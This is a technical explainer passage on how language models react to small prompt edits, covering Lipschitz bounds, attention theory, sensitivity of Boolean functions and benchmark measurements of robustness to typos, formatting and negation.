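# How smoothly language models respond to small changes in their input

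## What it means for a language model to be smooth

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model produces an answer by repeating this step, one token at a time. A model is smooth if small edits to its input change its behavior only a little. A small edit changes a few characters or tokens, for example by introducing a typo or replacing one word with another.

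Smoothness matters for safety. Users expect a misspelled question to get the same answer as a correctly spelled one. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, so they have to assume that the model would respond similarly to nearby prompts they didn't try. Several methods for explaining, steering or certifying models also assume something about how a model behaves near a given input. Whether such an assumption holds depends on which behavior is measured, because a small change to the input can shift a model's internal numbers only slightly and still abruptly change the words it produces.

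### From text to answer

Given the prompt "What is the capital of Spain?", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The model then looks up each integer's vector, called the token's embedding, in a table. Tokenization is already not smooth, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows by comparing 14 tokenizers. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits the typo into three pieces. Swapping two letters therefore replaces one vector with two or three different ones, with no intermediate steps.

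The embeddings then enter a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The transformer maintains a vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions, and the layers between them transform the vector at each position separately.

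*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final vector at the last position is smooth in the mathematical sense, meaning that it has derivatives of every order with respect to the embeddings, provided that the network's building blocks are smooth too. The paper also proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors, and billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. So even an extra space almost surely changes the final vector. The theorem does not limit the size of this change, because a function can have derivatives of every order and still be very steep.

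The model computes one score per token, called a logit, from the final vector. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) points out that this step is linear, so a token's logit changes by at most the length of that token's output vector times the distance the final vector moves. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities move at most half as far as the logits do, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026).

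Finally, the program picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. This process is not smooth, because no token lies halfway between "Madrid" and "Barcelona", and because each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

A small change in output is hard to define when the output is a whole answer. Two sampled answers to the same prompt differ by chance, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare distributions of answers in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They swap one token in the prompt for a close neighbor, sample many answers to both versions, and check whether answers to different prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt. They score the answers by meaning because different strings,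 such as "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", can give the same advice.

### Distances between texts

An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, such as one pixel becoming a thousandth brighter, but text changes only in discrete steps. Rauba and colleagues first write sensitivity to a token as the limit of the output change per unit of input change as the input change shrinks to zero. They then note that this limit has no meaning for text, and that the smallest available step is to swap a token for its nearest neighboring token. Measuring smoothness over text therefore requires a way to count edits.

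*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes the usual ways to measure the distance between two texts. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Dividing it by the length gives relative Hamming distance, so changing one token in a prompt of 200 gives a distance of 0.005. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, and it also works for texts of unequal length. Hamming distance and edit distance can differ sharply. For example, adding an "x" to the front of "abcdef" and dropping the "f" changes all six positions, so the Hamming distance is 6, while the edit distance is 2.

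The distance between two inputs also depends on the unit of measurement. "Doctor" and "doctro" are two edits apart in characters. In tokens, they are two edits apart under GPT-4o's tokenizer and three under Llama 3.2's. The Hamming distance in tokens is undefined because the two words have different numbers of tokens.

None of these counts reflects meaning, so Maloyan adds a semantic distance, which compares the vectors that a separate embedding model computes for the two texts. Its value depends on the choice of embedding model.

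### Slopes, bounds and predictions

Once inputs and outputs both have a distance, a single number can express how steep a function is. The Lipschitz constant of a function f over a region is the smallest L for which

distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′ in the region. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and a small constant means a smooth function. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the condition for any spaces that have a distance, so it covers texts as well as vectors. Over texts, though, it is easy to meet. Two different texts are at least one edit apart and a probability cannot change by more than 1, so the constant for a probability never exceeds 1. What matters for text is whether the constant is small enough to be informative.

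For a differentiable function of vectors, the Lipschitz constant equals the steepest slope anywhere in the region, as long as the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. Brau and colleagues warn that multiplying the constants of a network's layers usually gives a limit far above the network's true constant.

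A gradient, by contrast, describes a single point. It lists the slopes there, one per input coordinate, and the first-order Taylor expansion uses it to predict what happens after a step δ:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + gradient · δ + remainder

The gradient predicts how much a function's output will change when its input changes by a small step, and the remainder is the error in that prediction. For a smooth function and small steps, the remainder shrinks with the square of the step's length. A function is locally linear near a given input if its output changes in proportion to the size of the step, so that the remainder can be ignored. Whether this holds depends on how long the step is.

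The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how a prediction based on the gradient can fail. Softmax reduces to the sigmoid when there are only two possible tokens. If x is the logit of token A minus the logit of token B, then σ(x) is the probability of A. At x = −6, that probability is about 0.25%, and the slope, σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), is about 0.0025. If x then rises by 8, extrapolating from the slope gives a gain in probability of 8 × 0.0025, or about 0.02, but the actual gain is σ(2) − σ(−6), or about 0.88.

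| Starting point | Step | Gradient's prediction | True change | Lipschitz limit (step × 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.00026 | 0.025 |
| −6 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |

The gradient's prediction is accurate to within about 5% for a step of 0.1. For a step of 8, it is too low by a factor of about 45, because the curve is flat at the starting point and steep further along. If the same step starts from the steep middle of the curve, the prediction is four times too high. The limit in the last column uses the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant, which Luo and colleagues calculate to be 1/4. That limit always holds, but for a step of 8 it is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't rise by more than 1. The activation space of language models also has flat stretches next to steep ones, and researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus.

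In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) apply the same expansion to language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They take two prompts with the same meaning and approximate the difference in the log probability of the correct answer as the gradient times the difference between the prompts' hidden states. They use the length of the gradient times the length of that difference as an upper bound. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two hidden states grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Typos moved the hidden states further than formatting slips or paraphrases did.

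The bound is weaker than its name suggests because it covers only the linear part of the change. Liu and Chu drop the remainder, arguing that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, but their own measurements show such prompts moving apart from layer to layer. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

### Why a continuous score gives an abrupt choice

Suppose after some prompt the token "yes" has a logit of 5.00, "no" has 4.98, and every other token has negligible probability. Softmax gives "yes" 50.5% and "no" 49.5%. An edit to the prompt then lowers the logit of "yes" by 0.03. Its probability falls to 49.75%, a change of less than one percentage point, and greedy decoding switches from "yes" to "no".

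Every quantity computed before the choice of answer changed only slightly. As Brau and colleagues explain, the index of the highest score changes abruptly wherever two scores cross, however smooth the scores are. If the answers had been sampled instead, the share of "yes" answers over many runs would hardly have changed, so the same model can look stable or unstable depending on how one chooses an answer from its scores.

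A large logit margin protects against such flips. The margin is the gap between the scores of the most likely and the second most likely token. If the scores have a known Lipschitz constant L in ordinary Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues show that the top choice cannot change within a radius of

margin / (√2 × L)

around the input. With L = 1, a margin of 0.02 guarantees a radius of only 0.014, and a margin of 6 guarantees about 4.2. The guarantee concerns stability and not truth: a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the radius. Using it for a language model would also require a usable value of L for the whole network, and the jump from one token's embedding to another's would have to fit inside the radius.

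### Edits that should matter

A model that gave the same output for every prompt would be perfectly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it would be useless. A good model's output changes when an edit changes the prompt's meaning and stays the same when it doesn't. Edit distance can't distinguish these two kinds of edit, because changing the meaning by inserting "not" may add only one token, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them.

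Models can respond too much to edits that don't change a prompt's meaning, which is called prompt sensitivity. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that edited prompts lowered performance in both open-weight and commercial models. Models can also fail by responding too little to edits that matter. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and kept only negated questions with a clear meaning. When the eight models they tested had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open-source models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

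An edit can affect a model's internal activations without changing its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models react to negation internally even where the output doesn't reflect it. A model could therefore appear sensitive to an edit when measured on the residual stream but insensitive when measured on its answers.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models on both noisy edits and edits that change the task. They altered the statements of 50 programming problems and ran the models' code against the original tests, which a program should still pass if the edit is noise but fail if the edit changes the task. They report that 85% of programs still passed after 90% of the prompt was deleted. However, their protocol removes a tenth of the remaining tokens in each of ten steps, which would leave about a third of the text,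 so the true amount of deletion is uncertain. When they made changes such as replacing "max" with "min", only 54% of programs departed from the old solution.

That 54% is probably too high, because any program that failed the original tests counted as having adapted, and programs for 8 to 15% of the unedited problems failed them too. Much of the apparent stability depended on the descriptive name of the function to write. When a neutral name replaced it, the median pass rate after heavy deletion fell from above 85% to 65%. This kind of stability comes from recognizing a familiar exercise, and the same tendency can lead models to miss a changed word.

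### Typical edits and worst edits

Sensitivity also depends on how the edit is chosen. Average-case sensitivity is the expected change in output over edits drawn at random, for example from the typos that people commonly make. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest change over all edits within a given distance, and the Lipschitz constant is a worst-case measure. The two sensitivities can differ greatly. Brau and colleagues observe that perturbations which break a neural network are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

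Much of the gap between the worst direction and a typical one comes from geometry. Suppose the output is locally linear around some vector with d dimensions. Moving the vector a distance ε along the gradient changes the output by ε times the gradient's length. Moving it the same distance in a random direction typically changes the output 1/√d as much, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Elhage and colleagues report that the residual stream of large models has up to tens of thousands of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, a move in the worst direction has 100 times the effect of a typical move of the same size.

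Tests with random noise should therefore show little sensitivity, and they do. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) added small random noise to the embeddings of prompts from mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, and found that the likelihood of the model's continuation was highly insensitive to the resulting shifts in next-token probabilities. This evidence covers only random directions, and a noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any text that someone could type.

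Averaging a model's scores over real prompts hides how badly it does with the worst one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement in which Llama-2-70B-chat, by now an old model, scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with the best.

Trial and error is also a poor way to find the worst case in text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 10 million variants that replace one token and about 50 trillion that replace two. If 100 of the single-token variants made the model fail, a test of 1,000 random ones would miss all of them about 99% of the time.

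## What the transformer architecture guarantees about small edits

A proof can cover every edit, including the few that break a model and that testing can miss. All transformers share the same basic operations, so a theorem about those operations holds whatever a model learned in training. Most of the operations are easier to analyze than attention. For example, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix multiplication is simply the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

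### How steep attention can be

An attention layer updates the vector at each position by averaging over the positions it can read. The layer scores each of these positions by taking the dot product of a vector computed from the current position and a vector computed from the position being read. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the positions' vectors, after a further matrix multiplication.

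*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. Suppose, for example, that each vector is a single number and the score between two positions is the product of their numbers. If the current position's number is 0, all its scores are 0, so the layer weights every position equally and outputs the plain average. Raising that number slightly shifts the weights toward the larger inputs, which moves the average further when the inputs are more spread out. The slope of the output with respect to that number, at 0, is the variance of the inputs plus 1/N, where N is the number of positions. For the inputs 0, s and −s, the slope is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

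Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that scores positions by the distance between their vectors instead of their dot product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite, but the upper bound they prove grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of positions.

In a working model, a normalization layer limits the length of vectors before they enter attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) shows that for vectors within a fixed radius, the Lipschitz constant of attention grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. This also holds for the masked attention used in text-generating models, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

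The square root comes from tokens that attract a lot of attention. If all n positions attend to the same token, moving that token's vector by a distance ε moves each of the n outputs by about ε, so the output as a whole moves by about √n × ε in Euclidean distance. Castin and colleagues construct inputs that grow at this rate, so the limit can't be made much lower for prompts of realistic length. For extremely long inputs, a different limit applies, which doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with the square of the radius.

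Ordinary text is less extreme than the worst case. Castin and colleagues fed passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* to BERT, an early transformer, and measured the steepest slope of its attention layers at each passage. The slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the slope, compared with four times in the worst case. In GPT-2, an early text generator, however, the slope sometimes grew faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer inputs also had longer vectors after normalization.

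### Multiplying through the layers

These limits apply to a single attention layer. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 24 layers with a constant of 10 each give a limit of 10²⁴ for the whole network. The residual stream raises the limit further because it adds each layer's input to its output. Even a layer with a constant of 1 can then double a difference between two inputs, and 24 such layers give a limit of about 17 million.

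Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build smoothness into transformers from the start. They replaced each addition to the residual stream with a weighted average of the old vector and the layer's output, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 if the layer's own constant is 1. They also scaled down the attention scores, removed the normalization layers and, after every training step, shrank any weight matrix that stretched vectors by more than a chosen factor. From these factors they could calculate an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

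A tiny model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's texts. On internet text, models with 145 million parameters paid a high price for a small bound:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Loosely constrained | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
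| Very loosely constrained | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the ordinary one also needed four times as much training text. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, but the model is probably far less steep than that. Newhouse and colleagues note that its activations stayed small, which suggests it operates far from the worst case. Researchers still rely on such loose bounds because computing a network's exact constant is too hard in general.

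Even a bound of 10 is weak when the input is text. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the position whose vector moves most, so replacing one token can count as much as replacing all of them. They cap the typical size of an embedding's entries at 1, so replacing a token can move its embedding by up to 2. The bound then allows the logits to move by up to 20 on the same scale, more than enough to change the most likely token. Enforced bounds are more useful in small text classifiers, where they can help certify that an edit leaves the decision unchanged.

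### A guarantee for long prompts

A Lipschitz bound ignores the length of the prompt, although one changed token should matter less among 10,000 tokens than among ten. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that takes length into account. It covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for generating text, with compact positional encoding. Positional encoding is the way a model represents where each token stands, and it is compact if its vectors stay within a fixed limit however long the prompt becomes. The widely used rotary encoding qualifies. The theorem states:

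For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two prompts of the same length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's probability for any given next token differs by at most ε between them.

The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompt. If δ is 0.01, for example, the theorem covers up to 10 changed tokens in a prompt of 1,000 and up to 10,000 in a prompt of a million.

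The proof relies on attention taking a weighted average over tokens. When all vectors stay within a fixed limit, the attention scores do too, so no token can outweigh another by more than a fixed ratio. Each token's share of the average therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the prompt length. Masked attention complicates the proof because the first few positions average over very few tokens, so an edit to the first token can change them a lot. Pasten and colleagues show that these positions make up too small a share of a long prompt to matter at the last position.

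Changing the last token can change the prediction however long the prompt is, because the model adds that token's vector directly to the residual stream from which it predicts the next token, and no averaging dilutes it. The condition that the last token stay the same is often easy to meet in chat applications, where the software ends every prompt with the same marker.

### Why one token can still flip the answer

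The theorem doesn't rule out flips caused by a single token at a given prompt length. Suppose attention gives one token a score of s and every other token a score of 0. The weight on that token is eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1):

| Prompt length | Weight if the score is 10 | Weight if the score is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 tokens | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2.2% | 99.8% |

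With a score of either 10 or 20, the output at 200 tokens depends almost entirely on one token, so editing that token can change the answer completely. A token with a score of 10 loses most of its influence in a prompt of a million tokens, while one with a score of 20 would need a far longer prompt to lose as much. The theorem holds for both scores, but δ is much smaller when the score is 20.

If δ were 0.001, the theorem would cover no edits to prompts shorter than 1,000 tokens, because changing even one token would exceed δ. The proof shows that some δ exists but doesn't give a useful value. Its estimates depend on the largest possible ratio between two attention weights. If the vectors can point in any direction, the quantities that Castin and colleagues measured in BERT and GPT-2 imply a ratio of at least about e²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁷, which is too large for the length of any real prompt to offset.

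Even when δ is large enough, the theorem usually doesn't cover inserting a word near the start of a prompt, because the insertion shifts all later tokens and makes the Hamming distance large. The theorem also limits only how much the tokens' probabilities change, so greedy decoding can still switch between the two most likely tokens if their probabilities are less than 2ε apart.

### Testing the theorem

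Pasten and colleagues asked several models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros. They then changed zeros at random positions to ones, leaving the last symbol unchanged, and counted how many of 100 altered sequences changed the model's prediction of the next symbol. With one replacement, no model changed its prediction. With nine, a relative Hamming distance of about 0.05, nearly all models still predicted zero every time. They tested distances up to 0.5 and compared the results below and above 0.2, which corresponds to about 37 replacements. Replacements near the end had the largest effect, and those near the beginning had almost none.

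This is an easy case for stability, because a long run of zeros makes the model very confident and zero remains a sensible guess after a few replacements. A second result is more specific to the theorem. The models became much more sensitive when Pasten and colleagues multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. This scaling breaks the theorem's assumptions because it lets a high-scoring token keep its weight as the prompt grows.

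They also tested edits that should change the answer. They introduced a syntax error into each of 100 Python functions by replacing one token, such as "=" with "for", and asked models whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer in 21% of cases, and phi-4, a model trained largely on code, never did. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family responded to the error more often than smaller ones. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, both from 2025, did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases. These failures are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it, because a model may also miss an error for other reasons, such as weak knowledge of the language. Llama's result shows that one token can change an answer at ordinary prompt lengths.

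Pasten and colleagues show that this stability limits what any model covered by their theorem can learn. For example, a sequence with ones only at the square-numbered positions (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and zeros elsewhere differs from an all-zero sequence at a share of positions that approaches zero as the sequences get longer. A model that keeps predicting the all-zero sequence correctly, with some fixed margin, must therefore treat the other sequence almost identically and miss infinitely many of its ones. For the same reason, no such model can learn every repeating pattern. In their experiments, Llama 2 7B continued patterns with a short period correctly but failed beyond a certain period, and it handled longer periods when the prompt contained more repetitions.

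### Average sensitivity

A worst-case guarantee must hold even for a model with unusual weights. Researchers have learned more from asking which functions transformers tend to compute than from seeking such guarantees. They usually study strings of zeros and ones because every small edit then flips one bit. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits whose flip changes the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n.

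Parity, which records whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, has the highest possible average sensitivity. The string 101 contains two ones, so its parity is even. Flipping one bit gives 001, 111 or 100, all of which have odd parity, so the sensitivity at 101 is 3. The same is true of every other three-bit string, because a flip always adds or removes a one. For strings of length n, the average sensitivity of parity is n.

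| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits | Three-bit strings that no flip affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 | 0 of 8 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros?) | 1.5 | about 8 | 2 of 8 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 |
| Function chosen at random | 1.5 expected | 50.5 expected | 1 of 8 expected |

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. They first tested both with random weights, before any training. When the weights were drawn from a wide range, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs' functions were much more sensitive. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was lower.

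They then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much lower in the transformers. The labels had no pattern, so this difference reflects how each architecture labels strings it never saw.

### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

A transformer can in principle compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, but training rarely finds a solution that does. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit in a string of length n typically changes the result by about 1/n. Flipping any bit also changes the parity, so the network has to amplify this small difference until the output switches completely. It can do so with very large weights or with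 layer normalization, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries and therefore greatly magnifies small differences when that deviation is close to zero.

This amplification is fragile, because a slight change to the weights can move the standard deviation away from zero. Hahn and Rofin measure fragility by adding a small random change to all the weights and taking the average squared change in the output. For outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that as the input grows, this quantity approaches at least

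average sensitivity / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. For parity the ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. However small the change to the weights, a long enough input makes the damage this large. For majority and first bit, the ratio approaches zero, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

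Gradient-based training adjusts weights in small steps, so it has difficulty reaching a solution that works only at isolated settings of those weights. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, networks trained on parity became more fragile as the strings got longer. Networks trained on majority or first bit were orders of magnitude less fragile, and length made little difference. When a network did learn parity on 25 bits, its fragility jumped just as its error fell.

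Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If a model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Each step's sensitivity therefore stays constant however long the string is. Fragility remained low in strings of about 300 bits. Pasten and colleagues also note that their theorem stops applying when the number of reasoning steps grows with the prompt. The limits on sensitivity thus apply to a single prediction, not to everything a model can work out by generating text.

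Hahn and Rofin's proofs apply to encoders, in which every position can read the whole input, as inputs become very long. They do not show whether masked attention has the same limits.

### Strings that no single flip affects

Average sensitivity can't explain every predicted difficulty. The first-bit function has an average sensitivity of only 1, yet flipping the first bit changes its output on every string, however long. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the strings with sensitivity zero, where no single flip changes the output. Parity and first bit have no such strings. Majority has a great many, such as a string with 70 ones and 31 zeros, which keeps its majority after any one flip.

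The first result concerns standard transformers, which include a small positive constant in layer normalization to prevent division by zero. In such a network, flipping one bit changes the final vector by at most a fixed number divided by the length of the string. If the model must separate its two answers by a fixed margin, then beyond some length no single flip can change the answer. Flipping bits one at a time can turn any string into any other of the same length, so beyond that point the model gives the same answer to all strings of a given length.

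Without the constant, amplification has no upper limit, and some transformers escape this result. For this case, Kövér and colleagues prove a weaker result, which doesn't rule out functions such as majority. A transformer with random weights will, with probability 1, have at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width of the network and L its number of layers. Any function with fewer such strings, including parity and first bit, is out of reach for almost all settings of the weights once the input is long enough. By comparison, a function chosen at random has at least one string of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time, so the result reflects a real bias of the architecture.

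The theorem guarantees a large number of low-sensitivity strings, but this number is a tiny share of all strings. For LLaMA 7B, Hahn and Rofin give a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which makes the exponent about 59. If the formula already applied at 1,000 bits, it would guarantee about 10¹⁷⁷ such strings out of 10³⁰¹. In experiments, randomly initialized transformers had far more low-sensitivity strings than the theorem requires, and the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

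The required length may also exceed any used in practice. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn the first-bit function at moderate lengths, even though their theorem rules this out for very long strings. So a language model can depend heavily on one word in an ordinary prompt without contradicting any of these results.

### Irregular neighborhoods of tokens

A language model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, compared with two symbols for bit strings, and each token has its own embedding. Methods that treat nearby embeddings as similar inputs often assume that the embeddings lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close and has the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) developed a statistical test of this assumption in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*.

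The test counts how many other tokens lie within a given distance of a token, then repeats the count at larger distances. On a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension d, the count grows in proportion to the distance raised to the power d, so a plot of count against distance on logarithmic scales is a straight line with slope d. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53, so increasing the distance by 1% includes about 69% more tokens. A sudden change in slope is evidence that the tokens don't lie on a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also test a looser model, called a fiber bundle, in which the slope can fall but not rise as the distance grows.

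At a strict significance level of 0.001, GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B all had tokens whose neighborhoods failed the manifold test, and all except Pythia also had tokens that failed the looser test. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Llemma and Mistral use the same vocabulary but had different irregularities, so training shapes these neighborhoods. A neighborhood can fail because it has a sharp point or changes dimension, but also because it is a smooth surface that curves very strongly. Passing the test doesn't show that a neighborhood is smooth.

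Robinson and colleagues predict from this geometry that a prompt containing an irregular token will probably get less stable responses than a prompt with the same meaning but no such token. They prove that irregularities can carry through a typical transformer into its output if one collects enough output tokens. However, the test examines only the embeddings, not the responses. Its result doesn't contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that the network is differentiable, because a smooth function can still receive irregularly spread inputs.

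### What theory permits

The theory gives reason to expect that changing one token in a long prompt will usually have little effect on the next prediction, and that training favors functions that behave this way. For the worst-case edit, it gives either bounds too large to be informative or guarantees that hold only for prompts above some unknown length. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds. Only measurements can show how often small edits change a particular model's answers.

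## How answers respond to rewording, typos and changes of meaning

In early measurements, trivial edits to a prompt had large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalization of a label or the separator after it, on 53 tasks. They tried ten layouts per task and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order by at least as much. Kang, Baek and colleagues, in *When Format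 Changes Meaning*, later found that minor formatting changes still altered GPT-4o's answers, and they attribute this to unstable internal representations.

### Fifteen kinds of edit

*Brittlebench* tests newer models on a wider range of edits. It takes six benchmarks, which are standard sets of multiple-choice questions on science, logic, mathematics and other subjects, and edits each question in 15 ways that should not change the correct answer. Word-level edits add typos, delete common words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or a restatement of the question. GPT-4o also paraphrased each question by changing the words, changing the sentence structure or rewriting it without restrictions.

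Some of these edits are large. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a 40-word question gets about 20 misspelled words. The questions nevertheless stayed answerable. GPT-5 reviewed 2,400 of the edits most likely to damage a question and found only five that had removed necessary information. It agreed with human experts 94% of the time.

The models could reason before answering but had to put the letter of their choice inside a tag, which a program then read. The table covers prompts without worked examples. It gives the accuracy on unedited questions and the number of percentage points each model lost under the most harmful edit in each group:

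| Model | Accuracy, unedited | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 |
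| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 |

The last column is the mean of four worst cases, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.5 points when the edit inserted runs of up to ten spaces at random places, but by only 0.2 points when it put spaces around punctuation. Padding with spaces raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and larger models lost only slightly fewer points than smaller ones. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Adding quotation marks at both ends of the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by less than one. Paraphrases made little difference to any model except GPT-5.

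Adding spaces around punctuation, adding a persona and paraphrasing are very different edits, yet each lowered GPT-5's accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points. The spaces barely affected the other models. The similar losses suggest that something common to all these GPT-5 runs lowered the score, rather than the particular edits. The loss also varied widely across benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the worst paraphrase.

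More edits usually did more damage. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B lost accuracy fairly steadily as typos accumulated, while extra spaces and line breaks had irregular and mostly mild effects. Pairs of edits could do far more harm than single ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by up to about 45%, and the effect depended on the order of the edits.

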